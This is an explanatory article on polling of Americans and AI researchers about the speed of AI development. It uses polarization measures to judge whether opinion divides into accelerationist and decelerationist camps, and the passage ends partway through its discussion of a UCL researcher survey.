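# What polls of the public and AI researchers show about a split between accelerationists and decelerationists

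## What it would mean for opinion on AI to split into two camps

Accelerationists want artificial intelligence (AI) development to go faster, while decelerationists want companies and governments to slow it down or pause it. Journalists and people in the technology industry often present the politics of AI as a fight between these two camps. The fight is real enough among the investors, executives and scientists who take part in it, but other people may not divide the same way. Pollsters have asked the public, mostly in the United States, about the speed of AI development, and research groups have put similar questions to AI researchers. The answers can help show whether either group is split, but first we need to define what a split would look like.

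### Where the labels came from

The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI debate. The critical theorist Benjamin Noys took it from the science fiction writer Roger Zelazny and applied it to thinkers who hoped to transform society by intensifying capitalism. The AI sense dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user under the name Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer) announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users replied by asking what on earth e/acc was. That July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, offered what they called a physics-first view of the movement. They argued that thermodynamics favours forms of life that capture more energy, that intelligence and markets both grow out of this tendency, and that people should help it along. Regulators,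 in their view, work from models far too simple for the system they are trying to steer. Opponents already appear in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which ends with replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work.)

Those opponents did not choose the name "decel", a derogatory word that the e/acc community uses for other people. An essay on the blog Noahpinion, *Don't be a decel*, concedes that most decels probably would not think of themselves that way. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel as a person who thinks that technology is moving fast enough to cause very serious problems and should be deliberately slowed. Its entry for e/acc describes a much more extreme position, that technology should develop as fast as possible with no restrictions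 at all. "Decel" is also used more loosely, as in 404 Media's headline about Donald Trump, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

In September 2026 the news agency AFP wrote that the debate had "hardened into warring camps" with a cautious middle. Its guide, *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), puts Dario Amodei among the "doomers", although he runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems. It lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the accelerationists because he dismisses warnings of existential danger, which is a view about risk rather than speed. Prospect had described the 2023 boardroom fight at OpenAI in similar terms, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, remarked that online debate had begun to turn tribal. However, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023)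 described several groups with different and sometimes competing aims, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, rejected the idea of two opposing sides outright.

Even a perfect list of factions would cover only a few dozen people who talk about AI for a living, and the wider public may not be divided in the same way. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) describe how Warren Rudman, a retired senator, took the bitterness in Congress in 1995 as a reflection of polarization in the country at large. They call that inference natural, reasonable and potentially misleading. They also define polarization by how far people disagree, regardless of how politely they do it, a distinction that is useful for anyone who follows AI arguments online.

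### Four tests

DiMaggio and colleagues were writing when commentators spoke of an American culture war, and they wanted a definition of polarization that they could test with survey data. They divided polarization into parts, and three of the four tests below follow theirs. One of these tests combines two parts that they treat separately, the spread of answers and their clustering around two points. The fourth test, dislike of the other side, comes from later work.

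Suppose a pollster asks how fast AI development should go, on a five-point scale from "much slower" (−2) through "about the same" (0) to "much faster" (+2). In a two-peaked distribution, the answers cluster around two separate points, with few people in between. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If half the public picks −2 and half picks +2, the variance is 4, the most this scale allows. If the answers are spread evenly across all five points, it is 2. If 40% choose the middle, 20% choose each of the moderate answers and 10% choose each of the extremes, it is 1.2. All three distributions have an average of 0, so reporting only the average would hide the differences between them.

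Variance does not describe shape, however, and for that DiMaggio and colleagues add kurtosis, which replaces the squares with fourth powers:

kurtosis = (average of (answer − mean)⁴) / variance² − 3

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis gives a normal bell curve a score of 0. The score is above 0 when answers pile up in one place, below 0 when they are spread evenly, and −2 when they are split equally between two positions with nobody in between.

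| Invented answers, from −2 to +2 | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis | Share giving an extreme answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end (50/0/0/0/50) | 0 | 4 | −2 | 100% |
| Even spread (20/20/20/20/20) | 0 | 2 | −1.3 | 40% |
| Single hump (10/20/40/20/10) | 0 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 20% |
| Lopsided (50/30/10/5/5) | −1.15 | 1.2 | +1.3 | 55% |

The lopsided public is the most useful of these examples for reading polls on AI. Eight in ten of its members want slower development and one in ten wants it faster. Its variance is about the same as that of the public with a single hump. But more than half of its members give an extreme answer, so counting extreme answers would make it look more polarized than the public whose answers spread evenly over the scale. DiMaggio and colleagues warn against this mistake. The minority may be rich, loud and well connected, but that would not give the distribution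 a second peak.

Kurtosis alone cannot identify two camps. The even spread scores −1.3 without any peaks, so one still has to look at the bars. Kurtosis figures from scales of different lengths are also not comparable. Yes-or-no questions are worse because they offer only two opposing answers, so an even division looks like two camps however mildly people feel.

Members of a camp share more than one opinion. **Attitude constraint** is the degree to which a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to others. To explain why it matters, DiMaggio and colleagues imagine people who take an extreme position on every issue but flip a coin to decide which extreme. Opinion on each issue would be perfectly polarized, but two people who agreed on one issue would be as likely as not to disagree on the next, so nobody could organise them into a lasting movement. They say the result would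 be gridlock, not civil strife.

Their measure is Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of people's total scores with the variances of the separate questions. For *k* questions:

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

A poll could ask two questions, one on the speed of AI and one on whether companies should need a licence to build it. If half the public scores −2 and half scores +2 on each question, each has a variance of 4, and the variances sum to 8. If people answer at random, their total scores also have a variance of 8, and Cronbach's alpha is 2 × (1 − 8/8) = 0. If everyone who wants speed rejects licences and everyone else supports them, the total scores have a variance of 16, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 8/16) = 1. A pollster who reported the two questions separately would publish the same results in both cases.

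**Attachment to a group.** Conflict over an issue is more durable when people's opinions follow the groups they already belong to. In the United States the obvious candidate is the political party, and party sorting is the degree to which views on an issue follow party membership. Parties can become highly sorted without opinion widening across the public. If the single-humped public above were divided into two equal parties, with everyone who wants slower development in one, everyone who wants faster development in the other, and the middle shared between them, the parties' averages would be −0.8 and +0.8, but the distribution for the whole public would not change. DiMaggio and colleagues add the condition that each party must also be fairly united, since a divided party has trouble mobilising against anyone.

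**Dislike of the other side.** Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, argued that how partisans feel about each other is a more telling measure of division than how far apart they are on policy. Their measures include a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and a question about how a parent would feel if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. They found that American partisans had come to dislike their opponents more, and that this dislike was only modestly related to views on economic policy. They point to older laboratory experiments in which people favoured their own group even when all its members shared was a tendency to overestimate the number of dots in a picture.

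Mason (2015) described an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along". *Ideologues Without Issues* (Mason 2018) used an online survey of 2,500 Americans from August 2016 to separate how consistently people's views on six issues leaned left or right from how attached they were to the word "liberal" or "conservative" (how often, for example, they said "we" when talking about liberals). People with a strong attachment to the label were less willing to marry someone from the other side, even when their policy views were neither extreme nor consistent. A single survey cannot establish which way the influence runs, but it does show that people's attachment to a label can differ from the strength of their opinions. The labels "accelerationist" and "decel" could in principle breed hostility among people who agree about most of the substance. But this kind of hostility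 requires people to recognise the groups, and hardly anyone identifies as a decel.

In practice, public opinion meets some of these tests and fails others. In twenty years of American survey data, DiMaggio and colleagues found that abortion was the only issue on which opinion had become more spread out, more two-peaked and more constrained. Opinion on most other social issues had not changed in this way, and Americans had moved closer together on women's roles and racial integration. Over the same years, Republicans and Democrats had moved apart on ten of the eighteen measures. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found little general polarization. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, likewise concluded that the electorate's partisanship had changed but the spread of its views had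 not.

These studies track change over decades, but polls on the speed of AI go back only a few years, so it is more useful to ask how divided people are on AI now. For people to be literally split into accelerationists and decelerationists, there would have to be both two peaks in opinion and constraint across issues. Party sorting or mutual dislike without these would still matter politically, but it would be a different kind of division.

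### Four questions that sound alike

All of this assumes that the pollster asked about the right thing. Polls on AI measure at least four, and news reports slide from one to another:

- whether AI is moving too fast or too slowly at present
- what speed would be best
- whether to support a given policy, such as the six-month pause on training the most powerful systems that an open letter proposed in 2023
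- how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which people in the field call P(doom)

The first two questions are both about pace, but they differ. Respondents who say AI is moving "too fast" decide for themselves what it is too fast for, such as the law, schools or their own job. Someone who thinks Congress is too slow may say that AI is too fast and want quicker legislation without wanting slower research.

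A nurse whose hospital has just installed AI software that nobody trained her to use might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and that "somewhat slower" would be best. She might still oppose a six-month pause, because she expects that companies abroad would carry on and that the hospital would be stuck with the present version of the software. She might also put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1%. These answers are consistent, but a pollster who asked only whether AI is moving too fast would count her as a decelerationist, and one who asked only about the pause would count her as an accelerationist. If many people resemble her, two honest pollsters could reach opposite conclusions about the same public.

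The estimate of catastrophe differs most from the rest because it is a forecast rather than a preference. A person can think the danger is considerable and still want their own country to move quickly, for fear that someone more careless will develop the technology first.

### Samples and wording

Pollsters recruit a probability panel by random selection from the population, so in principle anyone could have been picked. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often people who answer surveys in return for small rewards. Pollsters correct for this self-selection by weighting or matching. For the surveys that Iyengar and colleagues used, YouGov drew a random target sample and then matched each person in it with a volunteer of similar race, gender, age, education and likely party. This corrects for differences in those traits, but they did not include ease with technology. People who sign up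 for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than their neighbours, which would be a problem for a survey about AI.

The response rate, the share of people approached who answer, varies widely between surveys. It is between 60 and 71% for the American National Election Studies, whereas Field emailed 1,090 AI specialists and got 111 replies, a rate of about 10%. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply hold similar views to those who don't. But if 1,000 researchers were evenly split over whether to slow AI down, and 15% of those in favor replied but only 5% of the rest, the survey would show a false three-to-one majority (75 to 25) for slowing down.

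The variance also depends on how people who answer "don't know" are counted. DiMaggio and colleagues left them out, reasoning that ignorance does not make a person moderate. If 40% answer −2, 40% answer +2 and 20% do not know, the variance is 4 if the last group is dropped and 3.2 if it is placed at the midpoint.

The wording of a question can also affect the results. Field asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Respondents could not answer that the current speed is about right, so those who think it is had to lean one way or the other. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and noted that answers in earlier surveys had shifted with the definition. A respondent who would welcome a capable office assistant next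 year might want to wait much longer for AI that outperforms the best scientists.

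## What the public says about the speed of AI

In 2026 several organisations asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Each found that a majority said "too fast" and a small minority said "too slowly". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found 63% and 2% respectively in February. The Economist/YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May, and a second poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) found 65% and 1% about three weeks later. A September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found 64% and 8% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), with 27% choosing "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide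 deck by a firm that also tests which campaign videos win votes for Democrats, found the smallest majority, 57%.

| Poll (2026) | Dates | Sample and panel | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Don't know | Too fast, without the don't-knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Jan 22–25 | 8,559, opt-in | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23 | 5,119, probability | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
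| The Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 1,549, opt-in | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604, opt-in | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | Sept 24–28 | 2,140, probability | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

These distributions are lopsided, with no second peak at "too slow". Even "about right" answers outnumber "too slow" answers by about three to one in the AP-NORC poll and by more than nine to one in all the others. The variance is also small. If "too fast" counts as −1, "about right" as 0 and "too slow" as +1, and people with no opinion are left out, the variance is 0.25 for Pew and 0.41 for AP-NORC. It would be 1 if respondents were split equally between "too fast" and "too slow", and 0.67 if they were spread evenly over the three answers.

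With only three possible answers, though, someone who wants AI to slow down a little gives the same answer as someone who wants to shut it down. The closest thing to a finer scale is a question about how people feel about AI in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an opt-in survey of 1,007 likely voters. In that survey, 34% were mostly concerned, 22% somewhat concerned, 19% neutral, 13% somewhat excited and 5% mostly excited. The variance is 1.5 and the kurtosis −0.8, so opinion is more spread out than in the previous section's hypothetical lopsided public. But the percentages fall at every step from concern to excitement, so there is no second peak.

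The type of panel makes little difference to the overall result. YouGov surveys paid volunteers, and some polls include respondents who answer in bad faith, a problem that Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* discusses. But Pew and AP-NORC used probability panels and found majorities of about the same size, so neither volunteers nor bogus answers can account for the result. AP-NORC's 8% for "too slow" is still several times the share in any other poll. Its question was about AI technology in the U.S., which may have led some people to think of American companies falling behind foreign ones.

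### Answer options and wording

The share of Americans saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% between the two YouGov polls, but this probably doesn't mean that people became calmer about AI. The second poll added "Don't know" to the first poll's three answers, and 12% chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was slightly higher in the second poll. YouGov also changed the question, from how people felt about the pace of AI to whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly", so the extra answer may not explain the whole difference.

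Blue Rose's January question was almost the same as YouGov's first one, except that respondents could say "Not sure", and 15% did. The shares for "right pace" and "too slowly" were nearly identical in the two polls (26% and 2% for Blue Rose, 27% and 2% for YouGov), while "too fast" was 14 points lower in the Blue Rose poll. Different companies ran the polls four months apart, so the results could differ for other reasons, but it looks as though some people who say "too fast" would rather say they don't know.

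Fox News found many more people in favour of speed than Pew did, because it offered no middle option. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December survey of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file. About 80% preferred a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks, and about 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Two months later, only 2% of Pew's respondents said that AI was advancing too slowly. The samples differ, but most of Fox's 20% would probably have said "about right" if they could. The 80% is hard to interpret too, because a person can want careful development at the present speed.

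Fox gave a reason for each option, and many Americans take one of those reasons, staying ahead of China, seriously. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the U.S. to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. When pollsters set this goal against safety, however, most people choose safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the U.S. might lose its lead. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls compiled by an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes a similar result from Gallup. In that 2025 survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety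 and data security even if AI developed more slowly, which is a milder position than wanting slower development for its own sake.

### The AI Policy Institute and the polls of 2023

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, discussed in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. If that survey is comparable with Pew's, the "too fast" group has since grown by about 14 points and the "too slow" group has not grown. Pew was then asking Americans how they felt about AI, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023.

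In August 2023, AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Public Citizen was still quoting the 72% in April 2026. The institute had commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters online. The press release, which also announced the institute's launch, said the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that the institute would use polling to press lawmakers to act. The institute now has a sister organisation for advocacy, according to its *New Polling*.

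The 72% and the 8% seem to come from different questions. AI Impacts' catalogue *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists two questions on speed from this survey. On one, 72% said that "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% said that we should develop and deploy it more quickly. On the other, which followed brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* also gave the result as 82% to 8%. The conclusion changes little, since 72% to 12% is still a large majority for slowing down.

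The wording of the options matters more. The catalogue shows no option to keep the present speed in either question, and "slowly and deliberately" pairs slowness with care. A March 2023 survey by the polling firm Public First did offer a middle option. The largest group, 39%, wanted AI development to continue at about the same pace, while 33% wanted to slow it and 11% wanted to accelerate it. People who wanted to slow down outnumbered those who wanted to speed up by three to one, compared with six to one in the institute's survey.

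AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that most people preferred slowing AI progress to accelerating it. It also warns that the AI Policy Institute is a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and that Public First may have an agenda too. Pew and AP-NORC have no such stake, and their results confirm the direction of the institute's finding but not its size, because they asked whether AI is currently too fast, not what speed would be best. In March 2026, Ipsos found that 66% of Americans agreed AI development needs to slow down. However, Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a given statement, and 76% also agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advancement.

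Critics have been harsher about Blue Rose. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, accuses the firm of using "leading questions and false choices" to test messages for Democrats, although it accepts that public anxiety about AI is real. Blue Rose told viewers of one test video that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. Yet its question about the pace of AI was plainly worded, and a smaller share of people answered "too fast" than in any other 2026 poll. A pollster's motives are a reason to read each question closely, but readers can't reliably infer from them which way the answers will lean.

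### Use of AI and optimism about it

People can want AI to slow down and still like it. Americans may be cautious about AI but optimistic about technology in general, and their use of chatbots seems to fit that. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. More said chatbots helped their productivity (30%) than hurt it (5%).

Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, 31% expected both equally and 13% were not sure. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI but were the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found similar views among 1,330 adult citizens, of whom 17% expected a positive effect on the country over ten years and 42% a negative one. Many people evidently use chatbots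 at work even though they expect AI to make the country worse.

Americans are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on the economy. In the second YouGov poll, 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, while 17% expected it to affect the economy for the better and 41% for the worse. YouGov notes that on many topics Americans are more positive about their own lives than about other people's. Answers about personal effects were more evenly divided than answers to any of the pace questions, but the question had no neutral option, and most people who took a side chose "somewhat" rather than "very".

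Americans also like many of the things that AI might do. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that could match human experts, and 70% said the same of economic growth. In the second YouGov poll, 65% agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we cannot yet imagine. But few people object to curing diseases, and a person can agree that AI will open up new ways of doing things without looking forward to them.

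Answers to general questions about optimism depend heavily on wording. On one slide, Blue Rose reports that 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, while 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the future development of AI. The slide shows no "unsure" option for the second question, and the word "development" may have made people think of better products rather than the effects of those products on everyone.

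Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called promoting technological innovation an extremely or very important goal for the government. Slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, while about 80% did about keeping AI under human control.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and views elsewhere may differ. Across 30 countries, Ipsos found that 59% of people thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said such products made them nervous, so at least 11% said both. Neither question was about speed. The contrast between the 59% and Pew's 16% overstates any difference between Americans and everyone else, because people find it easier to be positive about products than about society.

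### Support for pauses and bans

Pollsters have asked about various pauses and bans, and the answers vary far more than those to the question about the pace of AI. The 2023 figures below come from the AI Impacts catalogue.

| Pollster or sponsor | Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | March 2023 | Ban new research into AI | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a message in favour | 69% | 13% |
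| YouGov | April 2023, a week later | Six-month pause, in a follow-up with modified questions | 58% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
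| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress | Sept 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

Although the AI Policy Institute has an interest in the outcome, its 2023 polling found less support for a pause than YouGov's did, perhaps because "legally enforced" sounds stricter. Its 2026 survey contains the best evidence on how to interpret these numbers. Respondents strongly preferred a ban to no regulation, but they favoured mandatory safety standards over a ban by a wide margin. The institute says that support for the ban looks more like a rejection of the unregulated alternative than a call for prohibition, which seems right. It found the same pattern with data centres, which house the computers that run AI. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific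 rules, 57% chose to ban it, but support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, sponsored the Bryson Gillette survey. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, including benefits and risks, so they were judging systems far more capable than the chatbots they knew. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. These figures overlap because respondents rated each approach separately. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some supported both. When respondents had to choose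 one answer, 17% said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, 40% wanted a halt until it is proven controllable and safe, and 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

The Data for Progress poll asked more than 1,300 likely voters about an actual bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. AI Impacts had cautioned in its catalogue that Data for Progress may have an agenda and may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing the results. The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% may include people who wanted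 only one of them. People can support the bill without expecting a catastrophe. In the second YouGov poll, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

In the same month, 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said that AI was developing too fast. That is close to the 68% who supported the bill, but the polls used separate samples, so they cannot show whether the same people hold both views.

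## What AI researchers say about the speed of AI

AI researchers are much more evenly divided than the public about how fast AI should go. The most detailed evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts first ran in 2016. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. It repeated the survey in October 2023. It looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at six conferences and journals, found email addresses for about 20,000 of them and offered $50 for taking part. 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, and a journal article with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) covers both.

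### The pace question

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked "what rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Answer | Score | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | −2 | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | −1 | 29.9% |
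| Current speed | 0 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | +1 | 22.8% |
| Much faster | +2 | 15.6% |

Unlike most of the 2026 polls of the public, this question is about what speed would be best. The instruction about all projects also means that fear of a more careless rival is no reason to want speed, because the rival would speed up too. But nobody can change the speed of every project at once, so a researcher could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose every real proposal to slow down.

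In total, 38% wanted faster progress, 35% wanted slower progress and 27% preferred the current speed. The lead for "faster" is barely larger than the margin of error, which would be about three points even if all 2,778 people had answered this question. On the −2 to +2 scale:

mean = (−2 × 4.8 − 29.9 + 22.8 + 2 × 15.6) / 100 ≈ 0.15

variance = (4 × 4.8 + 29.9 + 22.8 + 4 × 15.6) / 100 − 0.145² ≈ 1.3

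The variance is close to that of the invented public with a single hump (1.2) and well below that of the evenly spread public (2) or the public split between the two ends (4). The kurtosis, about −1.0, lies between those of the single hump and the even spread. The answers have only one peak, at "somewhat slower", and the shares fall at every step from there to "much faster". So researchers disagree about the direction, but nearly 80% of them chose one of the three middle answers. Reporting only that 38% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower progress would suggest two equal camps, although most researchers on each side chose "somewhat".

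However, more than three times as many researchers chose "much faster" as "much slower", so any committed camp among them is more likely to be accelerationist.

Researchers were about as likely to want slower progress as Americans were in Public First's 2023 poll, but more than three times as likely to want faster progress. The comparison is rough because the wording differed and the researchers came from many countries.

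### Hopes and fears in the same person

If researchers formed two camps, one might be hopeful about AI and the other afraid of it. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. Respondents then divided 100% of probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

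Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the net pessimists did the same for extremely good ones. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68.3%) therefore expected AI to turn out well on balance but also saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

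Such a person might want faster progress, so that people who are ill now live to benefit from it, or slower progress, to give researchers time to reduce the danger. That may be one reason so many respondents avoided the extremes on the pace question.

Researchers gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a lower chance on average in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. The average for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The average for extremely good outcomes fell only slightly. A change in who was invited could explain part of this, but respondents from the two original conferences answered very similarly to the full 2023 sample. However, answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. The lower estimates for bad outcomes are therefore weak evidence that researchers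 became less worried, but there is no sign here that they were becoming more divided.

They agreed much more about safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI instead of improving its capabilities. In 2023, 70% thought society should prioritise it more, compared with 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. Only 35% wanted slower progress. If the random subset of respondents who answered the safety question resembled the rest, at least half of those who wanted more safety research preferred the current speed or a faster one. Supporting safety research is evidently a poor test of whether a researcher is a decelerationist.

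### Objections to the survey

Several researchers have objected to ESPAI, mostly because of its questions about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), says he declined to take part after reading the questions. Some required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival.

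O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran a rival survey at University College London (UCL), argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that ESPAI treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge. They say that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and doesn't let respondents describe the risks in other terms.

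These criticisms apply less to the pace question. It offers as many "faster" answers as "slower" ones, doesn't mention extinction, and doesn't require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, raised a problem that does affect it when she said that people with little email to answer, or a strong wish to be heard, were more likely to reply. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

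Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so it is unlikely that many left in protest. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought put the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, the same as everyone else.

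Grace's last argument is persuasive about the median estimate of extinction risk, but a median can stay the same while the shares on either side of a policy question change. A rough test is to assume that all of the 10.3% wanted slower progress and remove them from the sample, which would leave 27% for slower progress, 30% for the current speed and 43% for faster progress. Researchers would lean further towards speed, but neither side would have a majority. This test only corrects for an excess of worried respondents, and the 85% who never replied could differ in other ways. For example, AI Impacts found that women were about a third less likely than average to take part and generally expected less extreme outcomes.

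Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by giving random groups different versions of some questions. One group gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another gave a median 10% chance that the same disaster would result from people's inability to control AI. The second estimate should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster. The gap was far larger for forecasts of automation. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116.

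AI Impacts says these checks make the survey more trustworthy because readers can see how sensitive the answers are. That is fair for the questions it asked in several ways, but Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the pace question, so readers can't tell how much the wording affected the answers.

Surveys by other teams also found that researchers worry about AI, which suggests that AI Impacts did not create the worry by asking about it, though it may have found somewhat more of it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers at the same two conferences, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

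### The University College London survey

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, more than in any ESPAI. Their first report on the survey was UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which preceded the 2026 paper. They give the response rate as 7.6%, but this appears to count all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 completed it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the replies analysed were 4.3% of the number invited. ESPAI's 15% also includes people who did not finish, but excluding them would only lower it to about 14%. The UCL team did not pay respondents and acknowledges that people interested in its questions may have been more likely to answer.

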